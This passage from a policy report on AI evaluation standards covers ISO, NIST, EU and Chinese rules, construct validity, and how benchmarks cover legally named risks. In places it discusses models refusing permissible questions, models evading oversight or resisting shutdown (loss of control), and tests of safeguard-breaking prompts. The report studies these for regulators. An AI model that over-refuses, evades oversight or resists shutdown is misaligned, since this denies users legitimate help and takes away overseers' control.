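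The Starter Kit will probably contribute mostly methods to part 8, such as how to choose questions, analyse results and document a test. MLCommons describes ISO as setting broad objectives, which benchmark organisations then turn into precise metrics. This division is practical because committees take years, while a benchmark may need new questions within months. El Filali and Bedar similarly say that regulators don't specify technical details because such details quickly become obsolete.

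The drawback is that the numbers stay outside the process that gives a standard its authority. More than 35 national bodies were due to meet in Singapore in April 2026 to discuss texts such as part 8. If a company then uses AILuminate to show that it meets the standard, the hazard definitions, the grader and the reference system come from MLCommons, which can change them without a vote by any national body. MLCommons urges people to join the work because "standards are made by those in the room". That fairly describes both the formal standards process and the consortium's own, but governments have a formal route only into the first.

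### The United States, Europe and China

NIST has tried to speed up the earliest stage of standards work with "zero drafts". A small NIST team collects comments, writes a first text and hands it to a standards committee, which is free to change it. One of the first topics was AI testing and evaluation. Starting with a complete draft can help a committee finish sooner. The committee is also likely to keep much of the draft's structure, so people who comment early may have more influence than those who vote at the end.

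In January 2026, NIST also published draft guidance on automated benchmarks for language models. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark that suits a test's purpose, run it, and report the result, but it leaves the choice of benchmark to the tester. Like the Starter Kit, it is voluntary, and it could make results easier to compare without giving any one group's questions official status.

In Europe, standards have a stronger legal effect but have taken longer to produce. In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for the AI Act, and they missed the original deadline of April 2025. A draft on quality management reached public enquiry that October. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. The requested standards cover high-risk systems,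 such as hiring software, but not the general-purpose models that the AI Office supervises. A benchmark for those models can therefore gain influence sooner through the AI Office's contracts than through a harmonised standard.

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and contains the numbers that the other documents avoid. It groups 31 risks under five headings: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of sensitive services, for example through inaccuracy. Providers must maintain three banks of questions:

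| Question bank | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| General test of generated content | 2,000 | At least 90% of sampled answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% of sampled questions refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | At most 5% of sampled questions refused |

The third bank prevents a provider from passing by making its model refuse everything. AILuminate has no equivalent, and IMDA suggests a separate test for excessive refusals.

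In the Chinese system, the state sets the categories and pass rates, but the provider writes many of the questions. This makes some sense because the provider knows its service and can update the questions quickly. But two providers that both score 90% may have taken tests of very different difficulty, and each has a reason to write an easy one. An authority can correct for this by asking its own questions. With AILuminate, by contrast, an outside group writes the questions and nobody sets a pass mark. A test can accurately measure compliance with the censorship rules in China's categories without justifying those rules.

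### One test in ten languages

A standard method should give comparable results wherever people use it. The international network of AI safety institutes examined this in a joint test whose results appeared in 2025. Singapore led it, and the participants included Japan, Australia, Canada, France, South Korea, Kenya, the UK and the European Commission. They tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including English, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The questions covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to break the models' safeguards.

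The institutes translated a common set of questions, so the runs differed mainly in language. An AI model graded the answers, and people who knew the language reviewed them. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader both varied by language and type of harm. The grader sometimes disagreed with the human reviewers.

The variation in the grader is the harder result for standards bodies to deal with. If a model scores worse in Telugu than in English, the model may be less safe in Telugu, or the grader may be less accurate in Telugu. Translating the questions and repeating the procedure cannot show which explanation is correct. The institutes needed human reviewers for that, and a company running an automated toolkit may not have any.

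### When a voluntary test becomes hard to avoid

The Starter Kit and most standards become practical requirements only when someone with power over a company, such as a customer or regulator, starts to expect them.

The clearest documented route is through references in law. China's standard is formally a recommendation, as the "T" in its name indicates. But providers of many public chatbots must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, who use the standard's requirements in their review, so a provider that ignored the standard would struggle to launch.

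IMDA's own kit contains a smaller example, in which American rules shaped a test of a Taiwanese product in a Singaporean pilot programme. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese seller of software for screening job candidates, wanted its product to follow guidance under Local Law 144, New York City's law on automated hiring tools. A testing company, Asenion, created imaginary candidates who gave identical answers but differed in gender and race. It then compared their scores using the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that treats a group's success rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the reference group's rate. For example, if 50% of the reference group and 30% of another group are hired, the ratio is 60%, which is below the threshold.

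The evidence on procurement is thinner. Litmus is a government-built test with a default pass mark for the government's own agencies' chatbots, but IMDA does not describe it as a condition that outside suppliers must meet. In February 2026, MLCommons (2026) announced a programme that will offer official tests and a simple risk label for use in purchasing decisions. Its supporters include Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and KPMG. MLCommons already encourages organisations to refer to AILuminate when they assess suppliers. However, MLCommons wants its own test to succeed, and these efforts do not show that any public buyer requires it.

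MLCommons cites car safety as a precedent. It says the New Car Assessment Program's published ratings helped raise the share of five-star cars in one large market from a negligible level to more than 86%. The comparison shows how a rating could matter without a legal requirement, although safer technology and stricter laws may explain part of the change. Car ratings stay valid longer than chatbot grades because a car changes little after it leaves the factory, while a chatbot's developer can change the model or its instructions overnight. MLCommons therefore forbids developers from advertising a grade for a system that differs from the one it tested.

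Singapore may be building another route through accreditation. In October 2026, IMDA launched a second starter kit, for AI agents, along with an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, as AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reported. According to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026), the new kit examines which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what decisions it makes. If large customers begin to demand reports from accredited testers, and those testers follow IMDA's kits, a company may have to use the kits to make a sale. This forecast is plausible, but the scheme is too new to confirm it.

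Using the grades in insurance is even more speculative. An insurer could charge less for a chatbot with a good grade or refuse to cover one without a grade, much as insurers ask about locks and fire alarms. To set a sensible price, it would need evidence that products with better grades lead to fewer or smaller claims. AILuminate grades chatbots by comparing how they respond to artificial prompts, and MLCommons has not linked the grades to losses.

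## Construct validity and how to argue for it

An insurer that wants to price coverage for chatbots by their AILuminate grades first has to know what the grades measure. Governments face the same question with every test they adopt. Psychologists faced it long before language models existed, because they wanted to measure qualities, such as anxiety, that nobody can observe directly. They developed the idea of construct validity to address it.

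Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. It is easy to confuse with simpler properties. Suppose an agency gives a model 300 short programs, each with a security flaw, and the model finds 240 of the flaws. The test is reliable if the model scores close to 80% whenever the agency repeats it. The scoring is accurate if the marking software agrees with expert markers. The result has external validity if the model also finds flaws in the large, untidy programs that hospitals run. But the agency wants to tell ministers about the model's "ability to carry out cyberattacks", and the test could have all three properties without measuring that ability. An attacker also has to choose a target, get in unnoticed and move around the network, and a model could be good at finding flaws but poor at these other tasks.

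### An idea from personality testing

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should check before they publish a test. Researchers could compare the test's scores with a known outcome, or confirm that its questions fairly sampled a subject. Neither check was enough for a test of anxiety, because no single outcome defines anxiety and nobody has a full list of anxious behaviour. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explained what to do instead.

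"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a hypothetical test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since failure upsets ambitious students too. The scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. They have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. None of these results would be convincing alone, but together they make a good case that the test measures anxiety.

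Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relationships around a construct its nomological network. If a prediction from the network fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. They also pointed out that a single test can support some conclusions and not others: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) turned this into a procedure in which the tester states every claim between the score and its use, then examines the evidence for each. On this view, anyone who calls a benchmark "validated" should say for what use. DualChem, for instance, could be a good measure of whether models refuse risky chemistry questions but a poor one of how much they would help a poisoner.

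Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the test. Until evidence for the test is available, they wrote, users should treat scores as suggestions to confirm by other means and should not base final decisions on them. By that standard, an agency could use an unproven test to monitor models privately, but not to fine a developer over a score. They also held that a claim is unsubstantiated unless other scientists can review the evidence. Held-out tests make this review harder because their questions are secret, but an agency can still publish how often its grader makes mistakes and how the scores relate to other measures.

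Samuel Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, widened the idea. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two basic ways a test can go wrong. It can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, or its scores can depend on something irrelevant. Irrelevant factors can make a test too hard, as when a mathematics exam uses such difficult English that weak readers fail. They can also make it too easy, as when pupils already know the passage in a reading test. An AI model trained on the test questions has the same unfair advantage.

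Messick also counted the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objected that this combines two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. Cizek's separation is more practical for governments. A statistician can find out whether a score reflects a chatbot's medical knowledge, but has no special authority to decide whether the chatbot should replace a town's helpline. Messick's *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979) had drawn a similar line, treating the adequacy of a measure as a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use as an ethical one, so the two disagree partly about what the word "validity" should cover.

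Even so, testers have a scientific reason to watch for a test's consequences, because they can expose a fault in the test. If developers responded to AILuminate's disclaimer rule by adding disclaimers to bad medical advice, grades would rise but patients would be no safer, and the agency would learn that the grade had never measured the quality of the advice.

### From a score to a decision

Suppose the agency with the 300 flawed programs now wants to order the developer to withdraw its model. Following Kane's approach, its argument has five premises:

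1. The scoring is right: the model really found about 240 flaws.
2. The questions represent the domain: it would do about as well on other programs of the kind that worry the agency.
3. The score reflects the construct: the model succeeded because it has the skills of an attacker.
4. The result holds in real use: actual attackers would get similar help from it.
5. The decision follows: withdrawing the model is a sensible response.

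Each premise can fail while the others hold.

Scoring errors can be surprisingly large when the behaviour being measured is rare. If a chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, and an automated grader flags 95% of those answers but also 5% of the harmless ones, the measured rate will be 6.8%. That is more than three times the true rate, and most of the flagged answers will be harmless.

The questions may cover only a small part of the domain. If nearly all the 300 programs are student exercises in one programming language, a high score is weak evidence of performance on the software in a power station. Adding 3,000 more exercises of the same kind would make the score more precise but would not broaden the coverage.

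The score may reflect something other than the construct, such as memory. Programs from a public website may have been in the model's training data along with their solutions. The agency can check for this by renaming the variables and moving the flaws. These changes should lower the score much more if the model remembers the answers than if it understands the programs.

A result can also be correct in the laboratory but misleading about real-world use. In the test, someone has already picked out 50 lines of code and told the model that they contain a flaw, whereas an attacker may have to search millions of lines without a hint. The test can also underestimate what an attacker could do with the model, because the attacker might have better tools than the testers and weeks to try.

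Finally, the decision to withdraw the model may not be justified even if the model is dangerous. If three freely downloadable models find flaws equally well, withdrawing this one would barely slow attackers and would take it away from people who use it to repair software.

If the agency is 90% sure of each of the five premises, given the ones before it, it should be only about 59% sure that all five hold. The remaining 41% is not the chance that the model is harmless, since the model could be dangerous for reasons the test didn't cover. Because the argument needs all five premises, more work on a strong one cannot make up for neglect of a weak one. Testers are tempted to neglect the weak ones anyway, because checking a grader takes days and finding out what happens in real use can take years.

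### Matching the claim to the evidence

An official can also shorten the argument by claiming less, which is the main practical lesson of *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes a construct from a criterion, which testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same work, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), reduces the method to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. For example, high accuracy in arithmetic supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but not that it is intelligent.

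Salaudeen and colleagues divide the evidence into five forms of validity. Content validity concerns whether the test covers the relevant material. Criterion validity concerns whether its scores predict or agree with an outcome or an accepted standard. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the test. The other two are construct validity and external validity. All five matter, but some are trivial for a modest claim. Their main example is GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that developers often cite as proof of "graduate-level reasoning".

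| Claim based on a high GPQA score | What the claim is about | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model is good at graduate-level multiple-choice science questions | The criterion that GPQA measures | The questions cover these sciences, and the result holds on similar tests |
| The model is good at answering scientific questions in general | A different criterion | GPQA scores also predict results on, say, real graduate exams |
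| The model can diagnose patients accurately | A criterion that depends on a related but different ability | GPQA scores predict accurate diagnosis, or a tested theory connects scientific and medical reasoning |
| The model can reason | A construct | All of the above kinds, plus evidence that GPQA agrees with other tests of reasoning and does not mainly measure memory |

Salaudeen and colleagues found that the evidence in GPQA's original paper supports modest claims much better than broad ones. Experts wrote the questions, and specialists do far better on them than non-specialists, which suggests that the questions require specialised knowledge. But nobody had shown that the scores predict later performance or that they separate reasoning from recall.

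The distinction between a construct and a criterion matters in law. Article 51 of the EU AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", a vague construct that officials may assess with benchmarks. An official who instead says that a model completed a particular simulated break-in without help is describing a criterion and has much less to prove, but this narrower statement may miss what legislators were worried about.

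Salaudeen and colleagues also recommend requiring stronger evidence for claims that could do more harm if wrong. For example, a claim that a model can reason well enough for medical triage should be independently replicated. This standard suits a developer's claim that a product is good enough to use better than it suits a warning, because there may not be time to gather the strongest evidence about the most serious dangers.

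### Separating a construct from general capability

Claims about constructs are sometimes unavoidable. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes two kinds of good evidence for them. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests that measure the same construct by different methods. Agreement between nearly identical methods shows only reliability. Discriminant evidence is a low correlation between a test and tests of other constructs.

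A test can fail validation because it correlates too highly with a test of a different quality. In the 1930s, the psychologist R. L. Thorndike compared a test of social intelligence with one of general mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske picked out three parts of the social intelligence test. These correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with parts of the alertness test at 0.29 to 0.48. The data gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate quality.

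An AI safety test could have the same defect, because models that are better at almost everything may also do better on it. A simple model of a test score makes the problem clear:

score = loading × construct + effect of general capability + error

The loading is how strongly the score responds to the construct. Suppose two tests are both meant to measure how safely models behave. For simplicity, assume that every quantity is scaled to have a variance of 1 and that safety, general capability and the errors are unrelated. The correlation between the two tests is then the product of their loadings plus the product of their general-capability effects. The table compares a good pair of safety tests with a bad pair, and includes each pair's correlation with a mathematics test that has no loading on safety and a general-capability effect of 0.8.

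| | Loading on safety (each test) | Effect of general capability (each test) | Correlation between the two safety tests | Correlation with the mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good pair | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.64 + 0.09 = 0.73 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| Bad pair | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |

The two safety tests agree equally well in both pairs, so an agency that looked only for convergent evidence could not tell the pairs apart. The mathematics test shows that the bad pair mostly measures general capability. A high correlation with mathematics is not always a fault, because some constructs, probably including skill at cyberattacks, depend on general capability. But officials should still ask what the safety test adds to the general benchmarks they already have.

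Random error complicates these comparisons because it makes correlations look weaker than they are. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from random error, and the correlation that testers observe is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If the true correlation between two tests is 0.8 and their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.52. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the tests appear to share 27% of their variation when the true figure is 64%. An agency could easily mistake this effect of noise for evidence that the tests measure different things. Doubling the length of the less reliable test with similar questions would raise its reliability from 0.6 to 0.75 and the observed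 correlation to about 0.58.

Noise can make a bad test look valid. A safety test with few questions and an inconsistent grader will correlate weakly with a mathematics test, and its developers may present this as proof that it measures something distinct. A correlation between two tests therefore means little unless the testers also report how reliable each test is.

### The structured capabilities model

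General capability is hard to separate from model size in real data. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from the University of Oxford, Kearns (2026) examined the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of puzzle, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between scores on two kinds of puzzle was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size.

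Kearns first used factor analysis, a standard method in psychology for finding a few hidden qualities, or factors, that explain why scores rise and fall together. One factor accounted for 72% of the puzzles' shared variation. Earlier researchers had named a similar factor "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected the factor he found was largely a stand-in for model size, which by itself explained 47% of its variation.

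The thesis therefore proposes a structured capabilities model, in which an AI model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its scores. Each puzzle has its own error term, so a quirk of wording need not distort the estimate of a capability. The structured model also assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability grows, because a multiple-choice score starts at the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100%. With these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They roughly covered simple counting and parsing, common-sense judgement, and reasoning that requires keeping track of several steps.

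The results are less decisive than this suggests. The version with size scored better on two standard indices that reward a close fit and penalise complexity, but slightly worse on other measures of fit. A version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size also produced three main factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. So the curve, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the dominant factor. All three factors in the new model still rise with size.

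Kearns also tested prediction by withholding one kind of puzzle at a time, estimating capabilities from the other 18 and predicting the highest fifth of scores on the missing one. The new model beat its main rival on 12 of the 19 puzzles and had a lower average error (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was not statistically significant. The data also have little to do with official concerns, since none of the puzzles tests safety. An agency could still use the basic idea to check whether a safety score adds anything it could not have guessed from the AI model's size. It would need to know that size, which many companies keep secret.

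### Whether ideas about people apply to models

Psychologists developed these methods for human beings, and there are good reasons to doubt that they work for AI models. A correlation describes a population, and Kearns questions whether AI models form one in the usual sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The mix of models changes much faster than human abilities do. Many models are also near-copies of others. One earlier study began with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591, partly to remove redundant ones. A correlation across thousands of small models, old and new, may give an agency no information about the five leading models it is evaluating.

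Constructs developed for humans may not fit AI models. Someone who wins a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can almost certainly work out a restaurant bill, because human abilities tend to occur together in familiar ways. A model with the same score might lack the other abilities we would expect in a person. Kearns cites research in which changing only the names in arithmetic problems altered models' scores considerably, and argues against applying whole theories of human intelligence to models.

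These objections are strong arguments against taking a factor analysis of leaderboard scores at face value, and against labels such as "reasoning" whose meaning comes from describing people. They weaken the chain of premises much less. Messick applied the principles of validity to scores for objects and institutions as well as people. An engineer who tests a bridge must also know that the gauge is accurate, that the test load resembles real traffic and that closing the bridge is the right response to a bad reading.

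Models are in one respect easier to study than people, because testers can give the same model a question a thousand times, reword it freely, and start each attempt with no memory of the last. Testers can also adapt a check on coaching from Cronbach and Meehl, who noted that if coaching raises pupils' test scores but not their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. An agency could train a copy of a model on practice questions and see whether it also improves at different tasks that require the same ability. This requires the developer's cooperation or an openly available model, but not a population of models. Such experiments are probably more informative than another leaderboard correlation for an agency that has to judge a handful of leading systems.

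## How well existing benchmarks cover the risks named in law

An agency can check a test's validity only if a test exists for the danger it cares about. EU law names several dangers that lawmakers want tested. Existing benchmarks cover them poorly, though not as poorly as the most striking figures suggest.

### What Article 55 and the Code of Practice require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find, according to the legal text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The Act does not specify which tests to use, so many providers will rely on an approved code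 of practice. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither such a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the voluntary code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The part on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that signatories must always examine: CBRN attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of the public or of powerful decision-makers, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. It also lists 14 capabilities and 10 tendencies that may contribute to such risks, such as the ability to evade human oversight.

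Signatories may use question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming, uplift studies and other methods, but they must include open-ended testing that looks for unexpected behaviour. Their testers must be as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. Results must be reproducible and have both external and internal validity. Internal validity means that a result is true within the test and does not come from a flaw in the method. Signatories must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact.

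These requirements are demanding for a young field. A year earlier, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) had found no standards to promote the quality or legitimacy of general-purpose AI evaluations. The working paper proposed the same three qualities as the Code plus portability, meaning that different institutions can easily run the same test. The Code omits portability, though regulators would need it to check a provider's results.

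A benchmark score alone can't satisfy the Code, but it can help exempt a signatory from using independent outside evaluators. The exemption applies if the signatory may treat its model as "similarly safe" to an earlier reference model. Among other conditions, the model must score no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, within a negligible margin of error. Otherwise the Code requires outside evaluators unless the signatory cannot secure any after reasonable efforts, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises. So if the benchmarks miss a dangerous ability, the model could also go without outside testing.

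The Commission's own researchers reviewed about 110 publications that criticise benchmarks and concluded that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they test (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

### How researchers build benchmarks

Many benchmarks start as conference papers. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well such papers support their claims. UK AISI uses outside tests, and some of its staff co-wrote this critique of them.

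The team began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a language model benchmark or substantially changed one. They recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

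| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Some random sampling of questions | 17.1% |
| A comparison with human scores | 32.4% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence or argument that the benchmark measures what it claims to | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the benchmarks' definitions (47.8%) were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Two benchmarks can each define harmlessness clearly and still rank models differently on it.

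At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on whatever questions were easiest to obtain, which can distort results in ways that are hard to see. For instance, a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how the model handles larger numbers.

The lack of statistics matters for the Code's "similarly safe" rule. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If those questions are a random sample of the subject, the model's true success rate could plausibly be between about 50% and 70%. A new model that scores 58 may well be more capable than the old one, and nobody can tell whether the difference is within "a negligible margin of error" without calculating the error.

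Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. Researchers should define what they are measuring, exclude unrelated skills, choose representative questions, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also account for models having seen the questions in training, use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and justify the claim that the test is valid. Formatting is one example of an unrelated skill. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a strict format, so a model could fail a reasoning test because it misplaced a bracket.

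The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, they would give the same answer for about 76% of papers. The review describes the tests available to officials better than the ones they have chosen, because it leaves out tests that companies released without peer review and ends in 2024, before the papers on AILuminate and the Virology Capabilities Test appeared.

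### Pass rates, severity and likelihood

Another problem is that the Code calls for estimates of harm, while most safety benchmarks count failures. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them (79%) mainly or solely report the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale, such as earlier research or an industry standard.

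A pass rate counts an insult and a usable recipe for nerve gas as equal failures. If one chatbot produces 20 insults in 1,000 responses and another produces two such recipes in 1,000, the second scores better, with one-tenth as many failures.

The probability of harm also depends on how often people make dangerous requests, which a failure rate doesn't measure. Suppose two chatbots each handle a million conversations a day and mishandle 5% of dangerous requests. If one in 1,000 conversations with the first contains such a request, it will give about 50 bad answers a day. If the figure for the second is one in 100,000, it will give about one every two days. Yu and colleagues recommend combining benchmark results with data on real use, and show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk estimated this way.

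That recommendation suits common harms, such as bad medical advice, but is harder to follow for the gravest risks in the Code. Few people will try to make a biological weapon, those who do will hide their intentions, and one success may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A precise probability estimated from so little data could mislead officials more than a pass rate reported with a warning.

The review also found that 170 of the benchmarks test only for known types of failure with predetermined prompts, and that 143 rely on single exchanges, so they would miss a user who gets a harmful answer only after an hour of repeated attempts. The Code's requirement for open-ended testing addresses the first gap. However, the reviewers defined safety broadly enough to include fairness in medical imaging and self-driving cars, so their percentages are not specific to tests for weapons or cyberattacks.

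### Mapping 194,955 questions onto the Code

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks directly with the Code. They chose five tests that seemed relevant to the Code from those that five leading developers had publicly reported, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. By their count, the six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, supplies 59% of them, and BBQ, a test for social bias, another 30%.

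Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and tendencies that each one tests. Of three AI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, so the researchers had it label the whole collection. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions tested for hallucination, 31.2% for unreliable performance and 17.2% for discriminatory bias. The shares add up to more than 100% because a question can have several labels.

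The Code does not specify which capabilities and tendencies belong to which of its four risks, so the researchers assigned them. The table's last column separates the questions on dangerous abilities from the rest of their totals.

| Risk | Questions counted, and share of the collection | Main source of the count | Questions on the dangerous ability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 (88.2%) | Hallucination and bias | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
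| CBRN | 3,396 (1.7%) | Harmful use of abilities, and lawlessness | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 (0.8%) | Lawlessness | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 (0.4%) | Misalignment with human intent | None on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

The figure for harmful manipulation greatly overstates how well benchmarks cover that risk. It includes questions about facts such as historical dates, because a wrong answer is labelled a hallucination, but getting a date wrong is not manipulation. The totals also count a question twice if it has two of the relevant labels. The figure for loss of control is small but still too high. Most of the 813 misalignment questions come from philosophy exams and test whether a model knows ethical theories, which it could know and still resist being shut down.

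Gemini's automated labels agreed closely with the experts' labels, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale from chance to perfect agreement. But these averages depend on the common labels. Gemini gave the CBRN label to fewer than one question in 11,000, so the experts' sample of 597 probably contained none, in which case the check could not show whether Gemini recognises such questions. Labels also depend on interpretation, because one expert may see a question about how a virus spreads as weapons knowledge and another may see it as ordinary biology. There are small inconsistencies too, such as two totals for hallucination that differ by about 2,000.

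Prandi and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for labelling errors to explain. They are probably right about these six benchmarks, since school exams and tests of social bias are unlikely to include questions about escaping human control. Gemini may have missed a few such questions, but counting them would hardly change the conclusion.

The choice of benchmarks limits the result much more. The study left out tests from SecureBio, the biosecurity group that later joined the EU's CBRN consortium, although the researchers' own survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic reported using them. It also left out coding benchmarks as having little direct relevance to safety, and then found no questions about automating AI research, a large part of which is writing software. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, later described the missing capabilities as having no coverage in "the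 entire public benchmark corpus", which a study of six benchmarks can't establish.

Counting questions is also a crude way to measure coverage. A good cyber test might consist of 40 simulated break-ins, each taking hours. These would make up 0.02% of this collection if added to it, but an official would learn more from them than from thousands of exam questions.

Newer tests have narrowed the gap. DualChem alone has 600 chemistry questions, about 35 times the number of CBRN questions in the study. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) says developers have reported cyber and CBRN evaluations that allow models extra attempts or computing power. On loss of control, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found improvement in some capabilities a model would need to evade human control, so at least one government now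 measures them.

But many of these newer tests are secret or belong to one company or agency, and outsiders cannot easily compare their results. Prandi and colleagues knew that companies commissioned confidential evaluations, but objected that these were not part of a standardised, public system. That narrower criticism still holds. The EU tender pays for new tests of all four risks, but contractors will share them only with the Commission. This should help enforcement but do little for public scrutiny.

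### Turning a legal phrase into a score

A research group can start from the law and look for benchmarks that fit it, instead of checking old benchmarks against the law. The *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) did this for the AI Act before the Code existed. It translated the Act's requirements into technical ones, matched existing benchmarks to them, and tested 12 language models. According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), the suite contains about 27 benchmarks, and none of the models fully complied with the Act's requirements.

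That verdict depends on several choices that the Act leaves open. For example, the Act requires "robustness" of high-risk systems, which an engineer could reasonably take to mean that a hospital's software keeps working when a sensor fails. COMPL-AI's tests for robustness and resilience include reading questions with small changes that reverse the correct answer, and a test of whether models follow simple rules. These tests are sensible measures of something a lawyer might call robustness, but another group could choose different tests and rank the models differently.

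Someone must also decide how to combine the results. If a model scores 90% on the reading questions and 50% on the rules, its average of 70% may look adequate, but a regulator who cares about the weakest point would look at the 50%. Nobody can tell from the text of the Act which is right, and the answer probably depends on the product. Some broken rules can do less harm in a chatbot that summarises news than in one that handles bank transfers.

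Some legal requirements have no suitable test. For example, COMPL-AI has no technical benchmark for human agency, so its results don't measure whether a model meets that requirement. An official who saw only a total score might wrongly assume that it covered every requirement. The COMPL-AI paper acknowledges that current benchmarks have critical shortcomings and that providers might show better compliance by giving regulators private information. Its results are best read as one group's interpretation of the Act, which is useful for finding weaknesses but has no legal authority.

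AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues examined as a case study, takes its risk categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. These sources give it wide coverage, and the most comprehensive earlier benchmark it was compared with covered only 71% of its detailed categories. But because AIR 2024 draws on company policies as well as law, a government that adopted it would also adopt some of the industry's views about what counts as harm.

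### When the scoring is wrong

Even a test of the right risk can give a false result if its scoring is faulty. Caban describes a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks.

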